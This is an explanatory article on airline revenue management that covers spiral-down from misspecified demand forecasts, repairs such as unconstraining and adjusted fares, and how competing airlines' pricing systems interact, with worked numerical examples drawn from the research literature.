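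An early version of the paper, by Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), sets out the customers. Some buy only high-fare tickets, some buy only low-fare tickets, and flexible customers take whichever is cheaper at the time. In the version of the model most generous to the airline, it observes every customer, even those who arrive after the last seat has gone. What it counts as high-fare demand is then

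X = A + F − F(y)

where A is the number of high-fare-only customers, F is the number of flexible ones, and F(y) is the number of flexible ones who arrive while the cheap class is still open. A higher protection level y closes the cheap class sooner, which makes F(y) smaller and X larger. The airline's demand model leaves out this dependence. Its forecasting method is otherwise a good one, in the sense that it would settle on the right answer if the distribution of X held still. So the loop does not need missing data or careless statistics. When there are no flexible customers and the low-fare ones book first, X no longer depends on y in this version, and Littlewood's rule is correct.

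Kleywegt and colleagues give an example in which learning does more damage than the original error. A flight has 100 seats and an average of 150 customers: 50 who buy only the low fare, then 50 flexible ones, then 50 who buy only the high fare. The low fare is 70 per cent of the high one. The best protection level is 95, which earns about as much as 96.5 high-fare tickets. The airline wrongly believes that 75 low-fare customers will be followed by 75 high-fare ones, so its rule gives a level of 70. If it kept that level, it would earn the equivalent of 91 high-fare tickets. If it instead updates the level from its high-fare sales, the level falls towards zero over some 2,000 flights, even if it starts at 100, and revenue falls to the equivalent of 70 tickets.

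This flight is full throughout, so empty seats can't be the cause. Here the airline counts only tickets sold. Once the cheap class has sold out, high-fare sales can't exceed the number of seats held back, however many people want high-fare tickets. The sales records can therefore lower the estimate of high-fare demand but can almost never raise it.

A student thesis by Eijken (2009), *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, restates the 2006 theorems and shows how much the direction of the protection level depends on circumstances. In one case, every customer is flexible, demand is the same on every flight and the airline records every customer. The protection level then falls to zero if there are fewer customers than seats, stays where it started if the numbers are equal, and rises until the cheap class is closed if there are more customers.

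Another theorem covers flights on which high-fare sales equal, on average, the number of seats held back. If the airline models demand with a normal distribution, that number falls when the low fare is more than half the high fare and rises when it is less than half. It falls in the first case because Littlewood's rule protects fewer seats than the expected number of high-fare customers. Each protection level is then a little below the average of past sales, and it caps the sales that go into the next average. With an exponential distribution, the turning point is 1/e, or about 37 per cent of the high fare.

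Eijken remarks that low fares are often above half the high fare in practice, which would make spiral-down the usual case. The theorem covers only two classes, so it is less clear which way a system with many classes would move. In Belobaba's six-class example, the formula's ratio is 0.82 at the top of the fare ladder and 0.36 at the bottom, on opposite sides of both turning points.

The speed of the decline also varies. In one of Eijken's examples, 50 flexible customers want seats on a 60-seat flight with fares of $400 and $100, and the airline gives every past flight equal weight. It starts with the ideal policy and earns $20,000 a flight. The protection level then drops in steps of ten seats, each taking about four times as long as the one before. Revenue reaches its minimum of $5,000 on the 257th flight, or after eight and a half months of daily flights. Giving old flights as much weight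 as recent ones slows the decline but doesn't stop it. The loss of revenue also depends on the customers. In a simulation where half were flexible and the low fare was 70 per cent of the high one, the protection level collapsed within five flights under one forecasting method, but revenue fell by only 7 per cent.

All of this evidence comes from theory and simulation, so it doesn't measure how far a real airline's revenue spiralled down, though Kleywegt and colleagues say some practitioners already knew of the effect. It is hard to say how long the effect would last under human supervision. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024), a paper on stock control, finds a similar spiral in which censoring alone makes stock levels fall a little further after every sell-out, but acknowledges that any inventory manager would correct the forecast. An airline analyst has less to go on than a manager who can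 see an empty shelf, because a cheap ticket sold to a business traveller looks like any other sale.

### What unrestricted fares changed

Airlines had falsely assumed that each fare class had its own customers, but ticket restrictions limited buy-down enough to make the error tolerable. Meissner and Strauss (2009) report in *Pricing Structure Optimization in Mixed Restricted/Unrestricted Fare Environments* that established airlines then cut those restrictions to stay competitive with low-cost carriers. Fiig, Isler and colleagues (2010) explain in *Optimization of mixed fare structures* that an airline that kept its old software flew fuller aircraft at lower fares and earned less revenue overall.

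The airline loses revenue both from dropping fare restrictions and from spiral-down, and better software can recover only the second loss. Fiig and colleagues consider a flight with 100 seats and six fares from $200 to $1,200. If restrictions kept every customer in the right class, the airline would earn about $81,400. With no restrictions, everyone buys the lowest fare on sale, and the airline can earn at most $46,100, by offering nothing below $600. This 43 per cent drop results from the new fare rules, which managers chose under competitive pressure. Spiral-down adds to the loss, because a system that keeps opening cheaper classes will push revenue well below $46,100.

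### Repairing the forecast

The oldest remedy, which the industry calls unconstraining, is to estimate the demand that the airline failed to record. *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* explains the principle. If a class took 30 bookings and never closed, the airline looks for a demand distribution that makes exactly 30 bookings likely. If the class closed at 30, the airline looks for one that makes demand for at least 30 likely. This requires reconstructing when each class was open, and according to the paper, such preparation can matter as much as the choice of forecasting model.

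Unconstraining corrects for missing customers but not for buy-down. It can also count a customer twice. Someone who finds the $120 class closed and pays $300 instead may appear as both an estimated lost sale at $120 and an actual sale at $300. Methods that account for customers' choices exist, but *Gaussian Processes for Demand Unconstraining* judged them computationally demanding at an airline's scale and dependent on estimates that did not yet work well.

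More accurate forecasts don't make up for a wrong model. *Identifying and Responding to Outlier Demand in Revenue Management* (2019) simulated flights on which demand differed sharply from the forecast, and gave the system the correct figure. Under EMSR-b, the correction raised revenue when demand was lower than expected but reduced it when demand was higher.

Forecasting by willingness to pay goes to the source of the problem. Boyd and Kallesen (2004), in *The science of revenue management when passengers purchase the lowest available fare*, were early proponents. They divided customers into those who want a particular kind of ticket and those who always buy the cheapest. For the second group the airline forecasts how many people would buy at each price. Laasri and Revol (2025), in *Revenue Optimization with Price-Sensitive and Interdependent Demand*, a project done with Air France data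 in 2018, give a common formula:

share who still buy at price p = exp[ −(ln 2 / (F − 1)) × (p / lowest price − 1) ]

At F times the lowest price, half the customers drop out. Air France supplied a value of F for each product and each point in the booking period. If the lowest price is $120 and F is 2.5, half the customers would buy at $300. An airline that sold 90 tickets at $120 and none at $300 would therefore still forecast 45 buyers at $300, whereas the airline in the worked example forecast none.

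### Repairing the fares

A better forecast still leaves the airline overvaluing its cheap seats. When it opens a lower fare, it gains some new customers and loses money on the existing ones, who now pay less. Fiig and colleagues charge that loss to the lower fare. If R is total revenue and Q the number of tickets sold when class k is the cheapest one open, the adjusted fare is

adjusted fare of class k = (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) / (Qₖ − Qₖ₋₁)

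which is the extra revenue per extra passenger. The table shows it for their six unrestricted fares, with revenue calculated as if everyone could get a seat.

| Lowest fare open | Buyers | Revenue | Adjusted fare | Booking limit, standard EMSR-b | Booking limit, adjusted fares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,200 | 31.2 | $37,486 | $1,200 | 100 | 100 |
| $1,000 | 42.1 | $42,167 | $428 | 80 | 65 |
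| $800 | 56.9 | $45,536 | $228 | 65 | 48 |
| $600 | 76.8 | $46,100 | $28 | 46 | 16 |
| $400 | 103.7 | $41,486 | –$172 | 20 | 0 |
| $200 | 140.0 | $28,000 | –$372 | 0 | 0 |

Opening the $600 class brings in about 20 more passengers but only $564 more revenue, or about $28 each. Opening the $400 class loses money even if the aircraft has empty seats. The airline can feed the adjusted fares into the software it already owns, and EMSR-b will then keep the money-losing classes closed. Fiig and colleagues prove that, for deciding what to sell, the adjusted problem is equivalent to one in which each class has its own separate customers. The method appealed to airlines largely because they did not have to replace systems built in the 1980s.

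They tested both repairs in a simulator in which each passenger has a limit on what they will pay and the airline sees only past bookings. For an airline with no competitor and no fare restrictions, the new forecasts raised revenue by 15.8 per cent. Adding adjusted fares brought the total gain to 34.5 per cent, while the share of seats filled fell from 85 to 74 per cent. These gains are far larger than the few per cent that airlines usually credit to revenue management as a whole, largely because the baseline is an airline that follows standard software down the spiral with nobody intervening. Both gains were smaller when the simulation included a second airline.

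A simpler fix keeps EMSR-b and adds a guess at the chance that a refused customer will buy a more expensive ticket. In Eijken's simulations, this weakened the spiral but did not end it. He warns that stopping the spiral should not be the only goal, because some methods that stop it earn poor revenue.

### Experimenting with prices

Both repairs depend on an estimate of what customers would pay, and that estimate comes from the same booking records. The airline in the worked example ends up selling 90 tickets at $120 on every flight. Those sales are equally consistent with customers who would all pay $300 and with customers who would pay no more than $120, so the loop has produced records that can no longer reveal it.

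Gatti Pinheiro, Defoin-Platel and Regin (2022), in *Optimizing Revenue Maximization and Demand Learning in Airline Revenue Management*, study this problem for Amadeus, a company that supplies airline software. If a system always charges the price that looks best at the moment, its prices may vary so little that its demand estimates never become accurate, however much data it collects. Theorists call this incomplete learning. The paper cites research in which misjudging price sensitivity by 20 per cent reduced revenue by up to 4 per cent.

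Their solution is to pay for information. The system chooses prices to maximise

expected revenue − η × (uncertainty about price sensitivity / estimated price sensitivity)

where η sets how much the airline will sacrifice today to learn for later. They simulated a route with ten possible fares from $50 to $230 and only about four potential customers per flight. On a scale where 0 is choosing prices at random and 100 is knowing customers' price sensitivity exactly, the usual method scored about 71 and theirs scored 78. In one case the best fare was $70, but the usual method charged $50 about 40 per cent of the time. At $50 every potential customer bought, so those sales held no information about who would have paid more.

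The simulation tested the method under easier conditions than a real airline would face. Aircraft had unlimited seats, the airline had no rival, and the system had to learn only one number, whereas Gatti Pinheiro and colleagues say that real demand models may have up to 30. They also found the best η by trying 160 values in simulation, which a working airline is very unlikely to be able to do.

Experimenting also doesn't help much if the model makes the wrong assumptions about how customers choose. *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (2026) tested a learning program that used a model of customer choice to fill in results it had not yet seen. The program earned about 3 per cent more than a similar program without a choice model when its model was right, but 1.4 to 2.3 per cent less when the simulated customers followed a different kind of model.

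Airlines have run real experiments, mostly on extras. *Learning Choice Model Trees for Feature-Based Multi-Product Pricing* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports a 23-week randomised trial of seat-selection fees at an Asia-Pacific airline, with 190,220 passengers in 48 markets. A pricing model built from the airline's historical data raised seat revenue per passenger by 11.3 per cent compared with the airline's fixed fees, and revenue rose in 35 of the markets. *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* reports a 17-week pilot that raised revenue from premium-seat upgrades by 6.9 per cent per booking. Randomised tests were not feasible, so the researchers compared the pilot with a weighted combination of cases outside it. Their method also learns from past sales, and it requires that each kind of customer had some chance of being offered every price under consideration in the past.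 An airline at the bottom of a spiral would not meet that condition.

An experiment can also keep an airline from adopting a bad idea. *Second-degree Price Discrimination* (2025) describes an experiment in which an airline wanted to know whether a discount for choosing a seat early would let it charge more later. Passengers' responses suggested that it should hardly vary the price by timing.

These trials are better evidence than any simulation, but they compare entire new pricing systems with old ones, so they don't show how much an airline would gain by varying its prices to learn. Seat fees are also an easier case than fares because a passenger choosing a seat has already bought the ticket. A traveller who sees a fare raised as an experiment may switch to the airline's next flight, and the airline would then wrongly count that customer as lost.

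## What happens when rival systems ignore each other?

Formulas such as EMSR-b leave out competing airlines, so a system built on them makes the same recommendation whatever its rivals' current fares. Fiig, Goyons and colleagues, most of them Amadeus staff, point this out in *Dynamic pricing* (2016). The system still reacts to rivals indirectly, because their fares change its bookings.

### How a rival's fare reaches the forecast

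Two airlines' revenue management systems can respond to each other even if neither uses the other's prices, because each airline's prices affect the bookings the other uses to forecast demand. In the earlier example of a 100-seat flight with fares of $300 and $120, the airline expected 40 high-fare customers and held back 42 seats for them. Suppose a rival cuts its fare on a competing flight and wins ten of those customers. The airline now records about 30 high-fare bookings a flight. Once its forecast has fallen to 30, it protects only 32 seats under Littlewood's rule and offers ten more at $120. Some of the rival's customers buy them, so the rival's bookings and forecast change too.

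This kind of response is slow, and it can be wrong. An airline's booking records don't show whether a drop in bookings came from a rival's one-week sale or a lasting fall in demand. If the rival's flight sells out, the passengers it turns away make demand look strong, and the airline may hold back too many seats the following week, when the rival has seats again. The staff who manage fares can respond faster. Fiig and colleagues describe monitoring tools that find competitors' fare changes and match them by preset rules. But the airline can't tell from a matched fare whether the rival still has seats at that price.

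### Two airlines that each estimate demand alone

Some revenue management researchers thought this indirect channel might be enough, because demand estimates based on data from a competitive market might already include the effect of the competition. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015), in *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*, tested this idea with a mathematical model in which two sellers repeatedly compete in the same market. Each seller believes that its sales depend only on its own price, estimates that relationship from its own past prices and sales, and uses the estimate to choose its next price.

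A small example shows what can go wrong. It uses the demand model of Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, converted here into dollars and passengers. Two airlines fly the same route with more seats than they need, and each one's sales are

passengers = 120 − 0.4 × own price + 0.2 × rival's price

If both airlines knew this formula, the competitive equilibrium price would be $200, and each would carry 80 passengers and earn $16,000. Their combined revenue would be highest if both charged $300, with each carrying 60 passengers and earning $18,000.

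The airlines don't know the formula. Each fits a straight line to its own records,

passengers = α − β × own price

and then charges α / 2β, the price that would maximise revenue if the line were correct. To get some data, each airline tries $150 and $170 on the first four flights, independently of the other, so that all four combinations of prices occur once. Each finds that it loses 4 passengers for every $10 it adds to its fare, which is correct. Its fitted line is 152 − 0.4 × price, so both airlines charge $190 on the fifth flight.

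| Flight | Fare at both airlines | Passengers each expected | Passengers each got | New estimate of passengers lost per $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | $150 or $170 | – | 88 on average | 4.0 |
| 5 | $190 | 76 | 82 | 2.7 |
| 6 | $243 | 66 | 71 | 2.1 |
| 7 | $287 | 61 | 63 | 2.0 |
| 8 | $295 | 60 | 61 | 2.0 |

On the fifth flight, each airline raises its fare and loses fewer passengers than it expected, because the other airline raised its fare at the same time. Neither system has any record of the rival's increase, so each lowers its estimate of how much its customers care about price and raises the fare again. By the eighth flight, both are charging almost exactly what a single owner of the two airlines would charge. Statisticians call this error omitted-variable bias. The rival's fare is missing from the model but moves together with the airline's own fare, so the model's estimate of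 the effect of the airline's own fare also includes the effect of the rival's.

The fares stay high without collusion or any threat of retaliation. With its rival at $300, either airline could cut its fare to $225, carry 90 passengers and earn $20,250 instead of $18,000. It doesn't, because its fitted line predicts only 75 passengers at that price. It would discover the mistake if it priced one flight at $225 while its rival stayed at $300.

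### Where prices can settle

The outcome depends on how the two airlines' past fares moved in relation to each other. Let ρ be the correlation between them, which is 1 if they always rose and fell together, 0 if they were unrelated and −1 if they always moved in opposite directions. If both airlines' past fares had the same average and the same spread, the formulas in Baek and colleagues imply that the fares in this example can come to rest at

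resting price = 600 / (3 − ρ)

provided that the past fares also averaged that amount.

| Correlation of past fares | Resting price | Passengers per airline | Revenue per airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | $150 | 90 | $13,500 |
| 0 | $200 | 80 | $16,000 |
| 0.5 | $240 | 72 | $17,280 |
| 1 | $300 | 60 | $18,000 |

At each of these prices, as at the bottom of a spiral-down, the forecasts match sales exactly even if the model is wrong. The airlines in the first row charge too little because their fares used to move in opposite directions. Whenever one raised its fare, the other happened to be cutting its own, so both overestimated how many customers they would lose by raising fares.

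Cooper and colleagues found that prices can converge to the competitive equilibrium, to the cooperative solution that maximises joint revenue, or to one of many other points determined by the starting conditions. The outcome depends on what the sellers know and how they estimate the rest. In the example, an airline that already knew it lost 4 passengers per $10, and had to estimate only α, would end up at $200. If both airlines were certain that α was 120, estimated only β and had always charged equal fares, they would go straight to $300. Cooper and colleagues also show that both sellers can earn more with the wrong model than they would in the competitive equilibrium. So the old conjecture holds in some circumstances, but an airline can't rely on its data to make up for leaving competitors out of the model.

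Showing that a price can persist doesn't show that sellers will reach it. Baek and colleagues note that the 2015 paper, in its most general case, constructed a special starting history for each resting price. They instead let sellers begin with a period of independent random prices, as the two airlines did above. They prove that prices end above the competitive equilibrium when all sellers start below their best response to their rivals' average price, or all start above it. With two sellers, at least a quarter of the possible starting points meet this condition. In the example, if both airlines start around the same price and experiment very little, any start below $200 would eventually lead to fares of $300, and a start between $200 and $300 would leave fares where they began.

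Random variation in demand makes these boundaries less sharp. Baek and colleagues ran 2,500 simulations in which both sellers started at the equivalent of $198, just below the competitive price. About a quarter of the runs stayed near the competitive price, and the rest ended close to the joint maximum. Prices ended closer to the competitive level when the initial experiments were larger, because each seller then had more price changes that its rival had not happened to match.

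Continuing to experiment helps even more. Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, study sellers that continually vary their prices by small amounts. If the experiments are independent and demand meets certain stability conditions, prices converge to the competitive equilibrium, even when sellers can't see one another's prices. Prices typically end up above that equilibrium when sellers can't see their rivals' prices and their experiments are positively correlated. Each seller then behaves as though its rivals would follow any price change it made. Light and Wang suggest ordinary causes for such correlation, including pricing software that updates many clients on the same schedule and common reactions to shifts in demand.

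Competing airlines' fares are very probably correlated. Rivals file nearly identical fare ladders, and their advance-purchase discounts tend to expire at the same fixed points before departure, so their fares often rise on the same day. This doesn't establish that airlines overcharge as a result. The two-airline model has one fare per airline, unlimited seats and customers who never change, whereas real airlines open and close fare classes on flights that fill up. Protection-level rules such as EMSR-b don't choose a price from a fitted demand line. The model's result applies more directly to newer systems that estimate willingness to pay and set continuous prices. Baek and colleagues also found high prices in a simulation calibrated to apartment rents in Boston, but the simulation assumed that actual rents were competitive, and nobody has run the equivalent test on airline data.

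A model designed for airlines suggests the opposite. In *A game theoretic model for airline revenue management and competitive pricing*, Isler and Imhof (2008) simulated two airlines with one flight each and no fare restrictions. Each airline estimated customers' price sensitivity from its own bookings, then optimized its fares as if it were a monopoly. When the aircraft were large, fares fell to the lowest level available, and revenue was far below what a monopoly or two cooperating airlines would earn. Isler and Imhof separately calculated the competitive equilibrium for airlines with complete information and found the same low fares. This resembles the spiral-down of a single airline, but here even airlines that understood the market perfectly would charge the lowest fares, since an airline with seats to spare gains by undercutting its rival.

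The two results are compatible. When airlines ignore competitors, prices can end up at the competitive equilibrium or far from it, and the equilibrium price is very low when flights are close substitutes and seats are plentiful. Isler and Imhof argue that a repeated game would describe airlines better than the one-off game they model, and conclude that airlines can't fully automate dynamic pricing.

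### Who gains when one airline upgrades

The extra money an airline earns from a better system can include money that its rivals lose. In the two-airline example, suppose both airlines are stuck at $300, and airline A installs a system that takes its rival's fare into account. A cuts its fare to $225. Later, B installs the same system, and both fares fall to $200.

| | A's revenue | B's revenue | Combined revenue |
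|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has upgraded | $18,000 | $18,000 | $36,000 |
| Only A has upgraded | $20,250 | $13,500 | $33,750 |
| Both have upgraded | $16,000 | $16,000 | $32,000 |

A's upgrade raises its own revenue by $2,250 and costs B $4,500. Once both have upgraded, both are worse off than before, though together they carry 160 passengers instead of 120. But if the airlines had been stuck at $150, the same upgrade would have led A to raise its fare to $187.50. Both airlines would have gained, B more than A, and both would have gained again when B upgraded too. An upgrade can therefore raise or lower the industry's revenue, depending on the mistake it corrects.

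Simulations of competing airlines mostly show gains for the first airline to adopt revenue management. Cohen and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Belobaba and Wilson in which revenue management produced gains in a competitive market, especially for the first adopter. Part of the gain can be new revenue for the industry, as in the FlightGlobal simulation. This revenue comes from filling seats that would have flown empty and saving others for late bookers. Neither source exists in the example above, where seats never run out.

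Upgrades that respond to competitors have a more mixed record. Much of the evidence comes from the Passenger Origin-Destination Simulator (PODS), which began at Boeing and became the main tool of a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It simulates individual passengers choosing between competing airlines, each with its own revenue management system. Fiig and colleagues summarise a 2007 study by Lua in which one airline opened and closed its fare classes to match its competitor. The matching airline generally lost revenue and its competitor gained, because matching overrode the airline's own calculation of what its remaining seats were worth.

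In a 2010 study by d'Huart, also in PODS, an airline used its competitor's behaviour as information instead of copying it. The airline compared the competitor's lowest open fare class with the one usually open at that point before departure. It expected to lose customers if the competitor was selling cheaper seats than usual, and to gain some if the competitor had closed those seats early. This raised revenue, but the method assumed that the market was in a steady state and that the competitor's analysts never overrode their system, which Fiig and colleagues considered doubtful in practice.

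Fiig and colleagues proposed going further by calculating a price while the customer is shopping, with rivals' current offers as an input. They tested this in PODS and in the Altéa Benchmarking Engine, a simulator that Amadeus built. Early adopters gained consistently, and several airlines in the same market could benefit at once. Amadeus had an interest in this result, since one of the authors was developing its dynamic pricing product at the time. The gains also don't show whether the extra revenue comes from additional passengers, from existing passengers paying more, or from rivals still using the old systems.

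### A field experiment with fare ladders

Simulated passengers and rivals behave as their programmers decided, so a test with real customers is stronger evidence. Cohen and colleagues ran one with a large, unnamed airline. They tested the practice of matching competitors' lowest fares even when one airline's trip is clearly better than the others.

Airlines start a nonstop flight at the same fare as a rival's trip with a long layover and rely on their revenue management systems to separate the prices later. The nonstop sells faster, so its fare rises sooner. Cohen and colleagues suspected that this was wasteful, because by the time the nonstop reaches a suitable price, the airline has already sold many of its seats too cheaply and has few left for late bookers.

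The treatment group was 4,913 high-quality itineraries in 22 markets (city pairs), selected at random from a large pool of candidates. High-quality itineraries scored well on a standard industry index that ranks trips by features such as connections and departure times, but not by price. The airline raised the lowest fare on these itineraries, which moved the whole fare ladder up. It kept matching competitors' fares on a control group of 13,842 itineraries in 121 other markets. Its revenue management team monitored both groups and avoided special promotions. The higher ladders affected 86,246 bookings.

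Revenue on the treated itineraries rose by 0.26 standard deviations, and yield, the airlines' measure of how much passengers pay on average, rose by 0.23. A standard deviation measures how much results normally vary, so these figures are not percentages. Sales and market share did not fall. The airline sold fewer cheap tickets early and more high-priced tickets late. The benefit was greatest for busy destinations, popular departure times, long trips and competitive markets, and it disappeared elsewhere. Itineraries in the same market share customers and competitors, so the size of the test is better judged by its 22 markets than by its thousands of itineraries.

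The experiment changed the fares that staff gave the software, not the software itself. Matching was a human policy, and the algorithm had been partly offsetting its effects.

It is harder to say how much of the gain came from competitors. A steady market share suggests the airline did not simply take their passengers, but it could have replaced some of its early, low-paying passengers with late, high-paying ones who would otherwise have flown with a rival. In that case, part of its extra revenue would be the rival's loss, and the rest would come from its own customers paying more for the better flight.

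The experiment also can't show what would happen if every airline did the same, because only one airline changed its policy, in a limited number of markets. Competitors that automatically match fares might follow the increase, which would raise prices even for inferior trips. Or competitors might keep their old fares and fill their flights early with customers the airline had priced out.

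## Do systems that anticipate their rivals produce better results?

An airline that anticipates its rival sets its prices or booking limits based on what it expects the rival to do, knowing that the rival is doing the same. When every airline on a route does this, the result is a competitive equilibrium. How good that equilibrium is, and for whom, depends partly on what the airlines control. In the models below, competing through booking limits leads airlines to hold back too many seats for late customers, while competing through prices can lead them to sell too many early.

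### Competing through booking limits

In May 2003 American and United each had an early flight from Rochester to Chicago, ten minutes apart. Both charged $266 for a ticket bought 14 days ahead and $315 for one bought seven days ahead. A traveller who found American's cheaper class closed would probably try United, so each airline's booking limit affected the other's demand. In *Revenue Management Games* (2001, revised 2004), Netessine and Shumsky used these flights to introduce a game between two airlines.

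Each airline in the game has a fixed number of seats, a low fare, a high fare, and some customers who try it first. Both airlines choose their booking limits at the same time and can't change them later. Low-fare customers arrive next, and anyone who finds the low fare closed at one airline tries the other. High-fare customers then try for the remaining seats in the same way. Each airline knows its rival's capacity and the range of demand they both face, but not how many customers will try to book.

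Suppose both airlines have the 100-seat flight from earlier, with fares of $300 and $120. Each is the first choice of 40 high-fare customers, give or take 10, and there are more than enough low-fare customers to fill any seats on offer. A single owner of both flights would protect about 84 of the 200 seats, while two competing airlines protect about 89 between them. If a high-fare customer finds one flight full and takes the other, the single owner still gets the $300. A competing airline would lose it, so it protects a few extra seats, some of which go to customers its rival has turned away. The two airlines together earn about $36,640, 0.3 per cent less than the $36,760 a single owner would earn.

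The airlines could reach this equilibrium without modelling each other. If each applied Littlewood's rule to every request it received for a high-fare seat, including those from the other's overflow, they would settle on the same 89 seats. If each counted only the customers who tried that airline first, they would protect 85 seats and earn about $36,750, almost as much as the single owner. In this example, both airlines do slightly better when they ignore each other's overflow.

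Netessine and Shumsky proved that competitors protect at least as many seats as a single owner would, but their proof covers only simpler cases, such as one in which low-fare customers never switch airlines. The full game is harder because an airline's booking limit can affect its own demand. If an airline opens more cheap seats, fewer low-fare customers overflow to its rival. The rival then has more room for high-fare customers, so fewer of them overflow to the first airline.

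For the full game, they calculated both outcomes in 648 scenarios, with fares, capacities and demand based largely on US government data and earlier studies. The single owner offered at least as many cheap seats as the competitors in every scenario, and on average 9.3 more out of 300 or 400 seats. The chance that every low-fare customer could find a seat averaged 43 per cent under competition and 48 per cent under joint control. For high-fare customers, it averaged 76 per cent under competition and 71 per cent under joint control. Competition helped late, high-fare customers at the expense of early, low-fare ones. But the comparison holds fares fixed, and a real single owner would probably raise them, which could easily cost travellers more than the extra cheap seats were worth.

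The game also doesn't always have a stable outcome. In one example, heavy demand for cheap seats nearly always meant light demand for expensive ones, and vice versa. Each airline then did best by planning for one kind of customer or the other, and a small change in its rival's booking limit could make it switch. For any pair of fixed limits, at least one airline wanted to change its own. Netessine and Shumsky consider such a strong negative correlation unlikely in practice.

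### Partners on connecting flights

Airlines that cooperate can also make poor decisions if each considers only its own revenue. Under a code-sharing agreement, an airline sells tickets for its partner's flights as well as its own, and some passengers change from one airline to the other. Netessine and Shumsky estimate that in late 1999 roughly 15 to 20 per cent of passengers on the major US airlines were connecting to or from another airline. On the regional airline Skywest, the share was over 90 per cent.

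Suppose one airline flies from A to B and its partner flies from B to C, and each charges either $120 or $300 for its own flight. A high-fare passenger travelling from A to C pays $600, split equally between the airlines. When the first airline decides whether to hold a seat for this passenger, it ignores its partner's $300, so it sells too many cheap seats. If all the connecting passengers buy the low fare instead, the first airline closes its cheap class too soon, because it counts only $120 of the $240 each of them pays.

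When connecting passengers buy both fares, these errors partly cancel out. Netessine and Shumsky simulated two partners with 200 seats each and found that the partners usually offered more cheap seats than a single owner would. They lost at most 0.6 per cent of their joint profit, when three-quarters of demand came from connecting passengers, most of them paying high fares. That loss is similar in size to the gain an airline gets from better network controls, which Netessine and Shumsky note is often only about 0.5 per cent.

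The partners can recover this money by changing what they pay each other. Netessine and Shumsky propose that the airline selling a connecting ticket pay its partner a transfer price for the seat, using a formula they agree on in advance. The formula gives each airline a fixed share of their expected joint revenue, so neither can gain at the other's expense. Each airline can then keep its own software and still make the decisions that are best for both. The partners could also have set their booking limits together, but managers at airlines without antitrust immunity feared that the US government would treat this as an antitrust violation.

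### What a rival's sale is worth

*Dynamic Price Competition with Capacity Constraints* (Betancourt, Hortaçsu and colleagues, 2024) models airlines that compete on price. Each airline starts with a fixed number of seats and can change its price until departure. Customers arrive one at a time, at random, and each either buys a seat immediately or leaves for good. Every airline can see how many seats its rivals have left.

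In this model, any sale changes the future for both airlines. Let Π(x, r) be the profit an airline expects from now until departure when it has x seats left and its rival has r. Two quantities then affect its price:

own-scarcity effect = Π(x, r) − Π(x − 1, r)

competitor-scarcity effect = Π(x, r) − Π(x, r − 1)

The first is the future profit the airline gives up when it sells a seat, which is the opportunity cost from the single-airline calculation. The second is the future profit it loses when its rival sells a seat. This loss is usually negative, meaning the airline gains.

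One of the paper's examples, converted here into dollars, shows why. Two airlines have identical flights with one seat left on each, and two more customers will come. The most each customer will pay is equally likely to be any amount between $200 and $400, and the airlines can't tell customers apart.

If both airlines still have a seat when the last customer arrives, they undercut each other until the price reaches zero. If only one has a seat, it charges $200 and is certain to sell. A higher price would lose more in missed sales than it gained. An airline therefore expects $200 less from the last customer when its rival still has a seat than when its rival has sold out, so its competitor-scarcity effect is −$200. Its own-scarcity effect is zero, because its seat has no future value while its rival also has one.

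Neither airline will sell to the first customer for less than $200, because it could let its rival make that sale and then charge the second customer $200. Both therefore charge $200, and each makes one sale. If they had thought only about the first customer, they would have cut that price to zero as well.

When airlines have more seats to sell, they try to influence which of them sells first. Prices rise most when the airline with the fewest seats left sells one, because the market then comes closer to losing a competitor. That airline tends to charge low prices, while an airline with more seats tends to charge high ones, which sends customers to its rival. In the earlier model of identical flights in *Dynamic Price Competition with Fixed Capacities* (Martínez-de-Albéniz and Talluri, 2011), the airline with fewer seats always sells out first. When flights differ, it only tends to, because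 some customers prefer the other airline even at a higher price.

Competition is fiercest when both airlines have the same number of seats, so having more seats can leave an airline worse off. In one simulation by Betancourt and colleagues, early in the booking period, an airline whose rival had three seats expected more profit with two seats than with four. This never happens to a single owner of both flights. The owner also tries to keep both flights on sale as long as possible, because customers who have a choice will pay more.

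### The Bertrand scarcity trap

Each airline considers how a sale affects its own future profit, but not how it affects its rival's profit or later customers. Early prices can therefore be too low, so seats go to people who value them less than later customers would. Betancourt and colleagues call this the Bertrand scarcity trap, after Bertrand competition, the economists' term for competition in prices. They define a market as being in the trap if a minimum price at some point would raise both every airline's profit and the benefit to travellers.

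The example needs one more customer, who arrives before the other two. If this customer buys a seat, the airline with the remaining seat has no competitor. It charges the next customer $300, which half of customers will pay, and drops to $200 for the last customer if the seat is still unsold, so it expects to earn $250. Each airline would rather be in that position than sell its own seat for less than $250, so both charge the first customer $250.

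But selling a seat to the first customer costs more than $250. It reduces the expected combined benefit to the airlines and the two later customers by $275, from $600 to $325. If the first customer values the trip at $260, the sale wastes $15. A single owner of both seats would charge $275.

| Price for the first of three customers | Airlines' combined revenue | Travellers' benefit | Total benefit |
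|---|---|---|---|
| $250, two competing airlines | $475.00 | $162.50 | $637.50 |
| $275, single owner | $478.13 | $160.94 | $639.06 |

Travellers' benefit is the amount they would have been willing to pay minus what they paid. In this example, the higher price gains the airlines about $3 and costs travellers about $1.60, so the arithmetic doesn't support Betancourt and colleagues' claim that competition leaves travellers, as well as airlines, worse off. No minimum price would make both sides better off, so the example doesn't meet the paper's own definition of the trap. It does show that competition can allocate seats less efficiently than a monopoly.

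Airlines and travellers both gain from simpler pricing in the paper's second example, a simulation of two airlines with 10 and 20 seats in which customers become less sensitive to price as departure approaches. Betancourt and colleagues first calculated the full equilibrium, then replaced it with a simple algorithm that chooses from a list of preset prices and assumes the rival will keep its latest price until departure. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the algorithm raised the airlines' revenues by 0.91 and 1.08 per cent, and consumer surplus (the travellers' benefit) by 1.19 per cent. It charged more at first, which left more seats for late customers. The economists chose these settings to show that the trap can occur under a widely used model of demand, so the figures don't indicate how common it is.

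The trap can't occur in the versions of the model where airlines know future demand exactly. In those versions, competing airlines either fill their seats efficiently or charge too much, and a minimum price would only leave more seats empty.

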